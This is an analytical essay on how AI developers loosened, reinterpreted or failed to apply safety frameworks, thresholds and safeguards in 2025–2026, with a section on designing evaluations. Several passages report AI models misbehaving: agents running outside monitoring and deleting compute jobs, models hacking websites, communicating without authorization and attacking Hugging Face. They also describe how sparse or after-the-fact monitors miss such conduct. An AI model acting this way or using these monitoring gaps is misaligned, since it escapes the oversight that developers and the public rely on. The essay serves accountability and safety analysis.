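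Anthropic's deletion in early 2025 probably mattered less. In 2023, it and several other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including promises to share information about managing AI risks and to study bias. In March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed these commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. Anthropic (2026) now describes its work on voluntary commitments by subject, because the sets of commitments overlap. If the reply was accurate, the deletion wasn't a loosening, because Anthropic hadn't permitted itself anything new. The deletion did make the promises harder to find and check.

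Google loosened its AI principles in February 2025 by deleting a list of applications it would not pursue. The list had been in the principles since 2018 and included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Two Google executives announced the revised principles in a post but didn't mention that the list was gone. Reporters noticed the same day. In the post, the executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

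In response to publicity, Anthropic gave an explanation and Google offered at least a general argument. OpenAI's change was also publicized, but the requirement it removed is still missing from the April 2025 framework.

### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also change how it interprets its text without changing the text itself. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. At that level, its framework requires safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model deceiving or working against its developers, "for large-scale internal deployment". The list of safeguards sets no further condition.

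OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, describes how the company monitored its own staff's use of the model. The monitor reviewed the model's actions only afterward, so it couldn't prevent harm, and OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for the report its framework calls for. OpenAI argued that it didn't need that report because it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and it promised to make this explicit in a later version.

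The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by not following its own framework. The group argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified any unclear rule before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Calvin, of Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The description of the risk, which appears beside the list of safeguards, includes the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". A safeguard presumably addresses the risk described next to it, and a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to escape its restrictions and cause serious harm.

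An appendix to the framework, however, lists several claims that could show OpenAI's misalignment safeguards to be sufficient. The first is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, which OpenAI would support with evaluations of long-range autonomy. This claim would be nearly pointless if only autonomous models needed the safeguards, because any model it fitted would already be exempt. The stricter reading therefore seems better, though the wording is less clear than Calvin suggests.

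The two readings place the burden of proof differently. Under the stricter one, OpenAI has to show that the model lacks autonomy. Under OpenAI's, the company can leave the safeguards off until someone shows that the model has it. This mattered because the evidence was mixed:

- US government testers saw the model keep making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours.
- OpenAI's own testers saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor.
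- The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks.
- OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes and on its experts' judgment.

OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. In the same document, it treated the model as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If OpenAI had applied the first rule to autonomy as well, it would have needed the safeguards.

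OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there is no public sign that it acted on the complaint. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its separate framework for legal duties, so anyone making the same complaint about a newer model would first have to argue that SB 53 covers the Preparedness Framework.

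Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, raised the matter again in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He said those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The attack involved later models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February. But if the later models were as autonomous as he says, they needed the safeguards even under OpenAI's reading.

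### Safety reports that came late or never

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model wouldn't get one because it wasn't a frontier model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later, after critics pointed out that it was missing. Google said that the release was experimental and that it planned to publish a card when the model became generally available.

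Both companies had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, but they could decide for themselves which models were significant. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, dated the day after GPT-4.1's release, has the same weakness, because OpenAI promises test results for "major deployments" without defining the term.

Gallagher describes a similar dispute from February 2026. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". An update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems, scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that further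 evaluations by Google had confirmed the release was safe.

A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If she is right, the public used the new model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of its predecessor. The test scores are weaker evidence for her inference than they look, because a mode that thinks for longer should score higher even on the same model. Under the framework's wording, an improvement that large is material whichever model Deep Think was running on.

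### Eleven months without a filter

From May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its classifiers against biological weapons, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. This is Anthropic's most serious known lapse. It involved no change of text or interpretation, and the company didn't notice it for most of a year.

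About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but often could not screen out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. The setting also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have flagged, so there was no record of suspicious traffic to review.

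After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get dangerous answers, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

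The check was weakest for transcripts from safeguard testing, where an attacker was most likely to be. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job testing the safeguards at one of its vendors. That person's transcripts would have looked like part of an exercise. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378, they had about an 8% chance of reading any particular one.

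Anthropic also argued that the conversations were mostly short, whereas meaningful help with a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security findings, summarizes this reasoning. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people averages 2,660 each, or about eight a day, so a contractor could have spread a project over many short conversations. Nearly all the contractors were presumably doing their jobs, and Anthropic may well be right that the gap very probably caused no real-world harm.

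The company's February 2026 Risk Report did not cover these platforms. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low" and wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

### What each method of detection misses

No outsider could have found that gap by reading Anthropic's policy, which hadn't changed, or by testing its public products, where the classifiers were running. Each way of detecting unannounced changes works for only some kinds of change.

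| Method | What it has found | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing saved copies of a document | OpenAI's dropped fine-tuning requirement | Changes in practice or interpretation |
| Checking a release against the company's rules | The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Models used only inside the company |
| Testing a public product repeatedly | Unannounced changes in what models refuse to discuss | Safeguards on staff and contractor traffic |
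| Tips from staff and other insiders | Delays and disputes that never reach a document | Faults that nobody recognizes as faults |
| Outside review | Weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring | Anything beyond the reviewer's assignment |
| The company's own searches | Anthropic's contractor traffic | Activity that left no record |

Comparing documents with software takes little effort, but software can't easily identify which differences matter. In July 2026, the automated tracker ConductAtlas (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed a link in its Frontier Governance Framework from an article about teenagers to one about long-running models. The tracker correctly rated this change as low in severity. Recognizing a real loosening can take someone like Adler, who knows why the old requirement was there. A comparison also requires someone to have saved the page before the company changed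 it.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested products instead of documents. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, they repeatedly asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek about more than 400 social issues and tracked which questions the models refused. They found that this could reveal unannounced policy changes. A similar project could track filters against biological weapons, but its researchers would have to keep asking dangerous questions, and companies ban accounts for that. They would probably need the company's permission, and the company would then know which accounts to treat carefully.

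Insiders can see more, but they have to understand what they see and tell someone who will act. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. The 50,000 people on the unfiltered platforms were less likely to report a problem, because a contractor who got an answer had no reason to know that a classifier should have blocked it.

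Outside reviewers have the same difficulty when their assignment is narrow. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined one part of Anthropic's February report and found that the company's conclusion there rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The finding helped in judging the claim about automated research, but a reviewer of that section had no reason to ask whether contractors' biology questions were passing through a filter. A METR employee with a broader task spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

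A company's own monitoring can also miss a great deal. Anthropic's monitor for one large class of internal traffic samples 0.2% of it. If a model misbehaved in 100 separate exchanges, the monitor would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) of sampling at least one of them. In one incident, an employee's AI agents were running outside the monitoring, and people discovered them only because one had deleted a large number of computing jobs. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic learned of this only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

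### Carelessness and concealment

A change log that omits a change doesn't show whether someone left it out deliberately or forgot it. Establishing concealment would require evidence, such as internal messages or testimony, that people at the company knew about the change and decided to keep it from the public. Nobody has published such evidence about the cases here, and some of the facts suggest that the omissions were not concealment.

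OpenAI published its whole 2025 framework, so Adler could see that a requirement was missing. It also explained its reading of the disputed clause in the system card released with GPT-5.3-Codex. But a reader could easily have missed the explanation, which was on page 29, according to Gallagher, while the introduction said that the release was "activating the associated safeguards". Anthropic's faulty setting erased evidence of its own effects, as a deliberate cover-up might, but Anthropic then disclosed the gap when it apparently could have stayed silent. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad, but was surprised that the company chose to reveal them all, assuming it hadn't left out the worst.

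Anthropic openly withheld one incident from the August report. It had asked a Claude instance with access to internal messages and code to check whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. Claude judged that the withheld incident was among the most informative about whether the models are aligned, and argued that Anthropic could have published a less specific version. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair. Readers at least know that something is missing, which they wouldn't if Anthropic had deleted the incident without saying so.

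Sometimes part of a company knows about a problem and the rest doesn't. In a letter to Anthropic, Congressman Casar cites OpenAI's report on its own incident. OpenAI acknowledged in the report that one of its teams had seen models communicating without authorization in late May 2026. Nobody had escalated it. Casar asks whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw anything unusual in their test environments before July 23. The answer would help show whether the problem was poor monitoring, poor internal communication or a decision to keep quiet.

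Dates would also help with disputed interpretations. OpenAI said only that it had "recently realized" its clause was ambiguous. If it had published a dated note when it first noticed the ambiguity, readers could see whether it adopted the looser reading before or after it had a model that complied only under that reading.

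## Whether evaluations can show that a threshold has been crossed

A company's tests may not show whether its newest model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic had concluded that its earlier models fell short of its threshold for help with biological weapons, but its tests of Claude Opus 4 were inconclusive. It applied the stronger safeguards anyway.

In a precautionary classification, a company treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold because it can't show that the model hasn't. OpenAI did this for biology in 2025, for the hacking ability of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and for Astra that August.

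How long a developer remains unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on the capability being tested. OpenAI could settle Astra's cybersecurity level within weeks because testers can let a model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in. Anthropic was still unsure about biology after a large trial, since no one can let a novice finish making a pathogen as a test.

If a company adds a safeguard because it lacks evidence that a model is safe, the reason for the safeguard lasts until somebody supplies that evidence, even if nobody ever showed that the model was dangerous. A company that dropped the safeguard after another year of unclear results would have changed its burden of proof without learning anything about the model.

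### A survey with a missing answer

Automated research is harder to test for than hacking, because the threshold concerns a model's effect on a whole company's work. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic kept a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. In its Risk Report that month, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

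METR agreed with the conclusion but found the published evidence inadequate. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff, which METR criticized for its size, coarse answer options and question framing. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

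Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, which barely changes the numbers. Suppose 15 people answered and all said no. If they were a random sample of a large staff, up to 18% of the staff could still say yes, at 95% confidence. With 16 noes, the upper limit is 17%. It is more worrying that Anthropic mistakenly scored an inconclusive result as evidence of safety.

Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, as far as anyone can tell. But a survey this weak might have produced the same result for a more capable model, so it could not have justified removing a safeguard.

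### What has to double

The February wording left it unclear what AI had to accelerate. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set out two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would predict without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling.

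In Anthropic's example of the doubling, training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3³) in one year.

Researchers' work has to speed up even more than that, because better algorithms also depend on computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labor and experiments matter about equally. The speed-up in labor must then be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress requires labor to speed up about nine times. She estimates that labor must speed up four to nine times at the start of an acceleration,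 and perhaps ten times today, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

Under the reading that Anthropic rejected in April, AI that doubled researchers' productivity would have been enough to cross the threshold. On Cotra's rough model, the clarification raised that requirement to somewhere between a fourfold and a tenfold increase. Anthropic had a sensible reason for its choice, since the concern stated in the policy is that faster AI progress would make every other threat develop very quickly, but a change of that size is hard to call minor.

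By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had made the second route harder again in two places:

| Part of the definition | April | July | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the new pace must double | The rate expected without significant AI help | That rate, and also the fastest extended progress seen without such help | Harder to cross |
| Where the trend must point | It "could lead to" greater acceleration | It "seems likely to lead to" greater acceleration | Harder to cross |
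| Role of automation | Plausibly a substantial cause | The same | None |
| Use of forecasts | Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling | The same | None |

The new comparison with past progress explains Anthropic's remark that a speed-up doesn't count if overall progress is constant or slowing. Suppose good ideas have become so scarce that progress without AI would fall to half its old pace, and AI restores the old pace. AI has then doubled the rate of progress under the April wording, but not under the July wording, because progress is no faster than before.

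Whether that exclusion makes sense depends on the danger. Constant progress is no cause for alarm if the worry is that new abilities will arrive too quickly for anyone to prepare. But AI supplies half of the progress in this example, and a second worry is that people may then understand much less of how their company builds its models. Anthropic shares this worry, warning in its prospectus that it "may lose visibility across certain processes", as Zinner reports.

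The second change moves part of the burden of proof. If Anthropic saw a 30% chance that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration, that would satisfy April's "could" but presumably not July's "seems likely".

Mowshowitz calls the new wording "harder to parse but fine". Its timing is more awkward, because it took effect on July 8, a week before the date the August Risk Report describes, when the acceleration was very close to two by Anthropic's own figures.

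### An estimate of 1.97

In the public version of that report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

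METR read the private version. In November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

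The estimate missed the line by 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, gives an idea of the uncertainty. Its benchmark analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Brinsa report these results:

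| Method | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of the METR team, using redacted evidence as well | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models, and METR found that most of the other assumptions fit the data about equally well. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later increase look larger than it was. The July wording helps with that problem by comparing the new pace with the fastest extended period, not just the most recent one.

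Evidence like this can't meet a burden of proof for or against a crossing. If the researchers who leaned against a crossing put its probability at 45%, neither side could meet a standard of proof above 55%. The classification would then depend on which side had the burden, and Anthropic's policy doesn't assign it. The company considers the threshold met if it "determine[s]" that it is, so the people making the determination decide close cases.

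The definition also leaves the baseline unclear. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and the rest to things like hiring. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, then without AI it would have reached about 1.2, and twice that is 2.4. A doubled pace therefore meets the threshold if the baseline is the old trend, but not if it is the pace that would have occurred without AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, uses past progress as her baseline and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

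Better tests would narrow the range, but models are becoming too capable for the existing ones. METR often measures a model by how long people take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. When METR tested Mythos Preview, only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so METR gave no precise figure above 16 hours, according to The Decoder. A test that a model nearly always passes can still show that the model has an ability, but not that it lacks a greater one, so evidence that rules out an ability disappears first. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

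Outsiders have even less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. They also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in a recent system card, to about 1.9.

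Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a real drawback of disclosure, and arguably a safety risk too. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review but redacted nothing. METR had much better evidence in November but could publish much less of it.

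### Declared on a forecast

Anthropic used a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, to announce that it had met the threshold. Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had happened to it before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

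In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold, but called the judgment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card's concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected progress. Together, they show that the final decision depended little on testing any particular model.

Anthropic has a good reason to count forecasts as evidence, because a company that waited for benchmark scores to show faster progress would apply its safeguards one model generation late. By then, the faster research has already happened, and the models it produced may already be in use to develop their successors.

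However, nobody outside Anthropic can check the decision. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share, and Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. The company also relied on a prediction in February, about its rivals, when it loosened its promise to pause. The November prediction, which was about the company itself and led it to tighten its own classification, may seem more trustworthy because it brings extra scrutiny. But faster research is also a selling point in a prospectus, so even here the company's incentives don't entirely favor caution.

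The determination is still evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic made the threshold harder in July to avoid ever meeting it. With that aim, Anthropic probably would not have declared the threshold met four months later based on a forecast. The July wording may have delayed the declaration, but that is difficult to establish without the redacted figures.

### The new wording for biological weapons

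The May change to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons raised the level of help a model must provide but lowered the level of harm the weapon must be able to cause. In April, the threshold covered a model that could significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, make and use a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. The new version covers a model that can replace the scarce experts such a project now needs. A well-funded team with recent PhDs would have to be able to use the model to do everything from design to deployment without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19.

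Anthropic's May wording requires more help from the model than the April wording did, but less harm from the weapon. The April wording arguably covered a model that saves an expert team a year of work on a weapon ten times worse than COVID-19 but can't replace a specialist the team lacks. The May wording doesn't cover that model, but it does cover one that replaces the specialist for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19, which the April wording didn't.

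Anthropic said the new wording would better match the threat that concerned it. Mowshowitz accepts replacing experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. His worry seems justified, because a model that makes existing specialists much more productive could also be dangerous.

The May wording also makes it easier to prove that a model is below the threshold. The team must be able to complete the whole process, so testers only need to find one essential step where the model can't replace the specialist. Under "significantly help", they would have to show that the model's help was minor across all the steps. A company can therefore reduce its own burden of proof by redefining the ability, without changing any test or standard of evidence.

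This threshold affects Anthropic's commitments less than its subject suggests. Both before and after the change, Anthropic promised to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying threats and share recommendations with policymakers. Neither version commits Anthropic to the stronger security it recommends for the whole industry.

### Testing until the model passes

Even a clear threshold offers little protection if a company can keep testing until it gets the result it wants. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe model 10% of the time. If the company runs five independent tests and needs only one pass, the unsafe model has about a 41% chance of getting through (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten tests, the chance rises to about 65%.

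Evaluations can be biased toward reassuring results even if nobody cheats. Suppose a team gets a worrying result, finds a real fault in the setup, fixes it and runs the test again. The fault may well have affected the result. But people look harder for faults when they dislike a result, so they rerun tests that gave worrying results and usually accept reassuring ones without a rerun.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a test wrongly flags a safe model 20% of the time, and one alarm is enough to trigger a safeguard, five such independent tests will trigger it 67% of the time.

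A better rule is to decide in advance how many tests to run and count every result, so that retesting makes the decision more accurate instead of more lenient. If a model needs at least three passes out of five, the unsafe model gets through less than 1% of the time, and a safe model that passes each test 80% of the time gets through 94% of the time.

These figures assume that each test goes wrong independently, which is often false. If testers don't know how to prompt the model well, all five runs will underestimate its abilities. In the extreme case where the whole 10% comes from such a shared flaw, the five runs pass or fail together, and requiring three passes is no stricter than requiring one. Asking the 16 Anthropic staff the same survey questions five times would not have made the survey much more informative. To learn something new, a company has to change the method or the testers.

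### One line for on, a lower one for off

Random errors can also put a model's score on the wrong side of a threshold when its true ability is close to it. Mowshowitz reports that on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A company with a threshold of 52% would have applied a safeguard to the first model but not to the second, though nobody seems to think the second is much less capable.

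One remedy is to use two lines, as a thermostat does to stop a heater from constantly switching on and off. A score above the upper line switches the safeguard on, and only a score below the lower line switches it off. Suppose the upper line is 50, the lower line is 40, and test scores vary around a model's true ability with a standard deviation of 5. The table shows how likely a single test is to switch off a safeguard that is already on:

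| True ability | One line at 50 | Lines at 50 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 50% | 2% |
| 45 | 84% | 16% |
| 35 | 99.9% | 84% |

Using two lines instead of one helps most when a company retests. If a model's true ability is 55, the second line cuts its chance of losing its safeguard at some point in five tests from 58% to under 1%.

The drawback is that the safeguard can stay on for a model that doesn't need it, like the one at 45. If an unlucky score switches it on, each later test has only a 16% chance of switching it off, so it will last about six more tests on average. At one test every six months, that is roughly three years of blocked research and lost customers. The gap between the lines should therefore depend on how much scores vary and how harmful each kind of mistake is. The cost-based rule for when a safeguard is worth keeping can help a company choose where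 to put the lines.

Two lines are a cruder rule than one, but easier for outsiders to check. The lower line gives extra weight to whatever is already in place, so people who favor a single standard in both directions are right, in principle, to object to it. A company that combined all its results could do better with one line, because the average of five independent scores varies by only about 2.2 points, compared with 5 for a single score. But averaging works only while the model and the test stay the same, and companies replace both every few months.

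The rule also misses a dangerous model that scores below the upper line by chance on its first test. If that line is 50, a model whose true score is 55 has a 16% chance of never triggering the safeguard. A precautionary classification reduces this risk because the company applies the safeguard when a result is close to the line.

Anthropic's table lists only one threshold for each capability. For automated research, it includes a suggestion that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible, but it gives no criterion for deciding that the company has dropped back below the threshold it declared met in November. If the next estimate of the acceleration were 1.7, the drop could easily be noise. With a second, lower threshold, Anthropic would wait for a larger drop before concluding that it had dropped back. But METR's estimates for the same period ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending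 on the assumptions. To be safely outside that range, the lower threshold would have to be near 1, where AI hardly speeds up research, and Anthropic would probably never get back below it.

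## What a sufficient case for relaxing a safeguard contains

A company might switch off a safeguard because a test score is low enough. Companies more often say that something better has replaced the safeguard, or that the danger has turned out smaller than they feared. To judge such a claim fairly, a critic needs the company's whole argument, and the safety case is a good model for setting it out.

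A safety case consists of a claim, an argument, evidence and a rebuttal. Suppose a company wants to release a model that knows a lot about biology. The company claims that the release won't help a novice make a weapon. It argues that a novice would need the model's help at several stages, and that a filter blocks this help. Its evidence is a record of attempts to get past the filter. Its rebuttal covers the ways the argument could fail, such as a novice splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces.

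Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil rigs and aircraft, with mixed results. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. Many of the people involved had already assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

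This mistake is even easier to make about a safeguard, because one that works perfectly can look useless. A company that wants to remove a safeguard has to turn the usual safety case round and argue that the risk will stay acceptable without it. The case should answer five questions:

1. What did the safeguard prevent? A year without incidents doesn't answer this, but a log of what the filter stopped might.
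2. What has changed since the company adopted it?
3. What replaces it, or why does nothing need to?
4. How would the company notice that it had made a mistake?
5. Which result would bring the safeguard back, and who would have to act on it?

Some forecasters doubt that safety cases can be relied on much yet. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that contested judgment calls about blocking a model "seem intractable to avoid" in the current state of risk assessment. His group, the AI Futures Project, would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research than make each new model wait for adequate safeguards. The objection is weaker for a single safeguard, because a developer replacing a filter can run the old and new ones on the same requests, whereas a developer about to train a model has to argue about abilities nobody has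 seen. Comparing the filters can show whether the risk has gone up, though not how much risk is acceptable.

### ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had mitigated the serious mental-health problems associated with ChatGPT and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reported that the chatbot would get more personality and eventually write erotica for verified adults.

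OpenAI published its data 13 days later in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It compared the default model of August 15 with an October 3 update that more than 170 clinicians had helped prepare.

| Area | Users showing signs in a given week | Acceptable answers on hard test cases, August and October | Estimated fall in poor answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
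| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% and 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% and 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 50% and 97% | 80% |

This is decent evidence that OpenAI could replace the restrictions with a model that handles distress better. The jump from 27% to 92% probably overstates the improvement, though. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built its new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score low. Clinicians who rated more than 1,800 answers found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers, but they compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

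The bigger gap is that OpenAI tested the wrong model for this purpose. The October update didn't yet have the promised personality and didn't write erotica for adults, so its scores couldn't show how someone in distress would fare with a chatbot with those features. These users are only 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a week, but that is 150,000 people for every 100 million.

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, demanded proof in a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Although he no longer worked there, his essay is the best public account of why OpenAI restricted erotica. He recalled that his team banned erotic uses in 2021, after a customer's role-playing game kept turning into sexual fantasy. The team worried mostly about how intensely users became attached to chatbots.

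Adler wanted OpenAI to report on mental-health risks regularly, perhaps every quarter. Deepfake Watch quotes his objection that OpenAI had published its users' rates of suicidal planning and psychosis "without comparison to rates from the past few months". OpenAI had compared its models, but Adler was right that it gave no trend for its users. A trend would have been hard to interpret, because OpenAI was still refining how it counted and warned that later figures might not be comparable. It could have avoided this problem by applying its newest method to a sample of older conversations.

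OpenAI twice delayed the launch of erotica in ChatGPT and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company's system for guessing users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. If it misclassified minors and adults at the same rate, then among 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, it would let in 10 minors and shut out 90 adults. Advisers warned about unhealthy attachments, the same worry as in 2021, and some investors thought the feature wasn't worth the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

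OpenAI said it would do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. That is roughly the evidence Adler had asked for, and OpenAI should have gathered it before the announcement. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic had a much better case when it widened access to its strongest hacking model. In April 2026 it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, and on June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Less than three months before that release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

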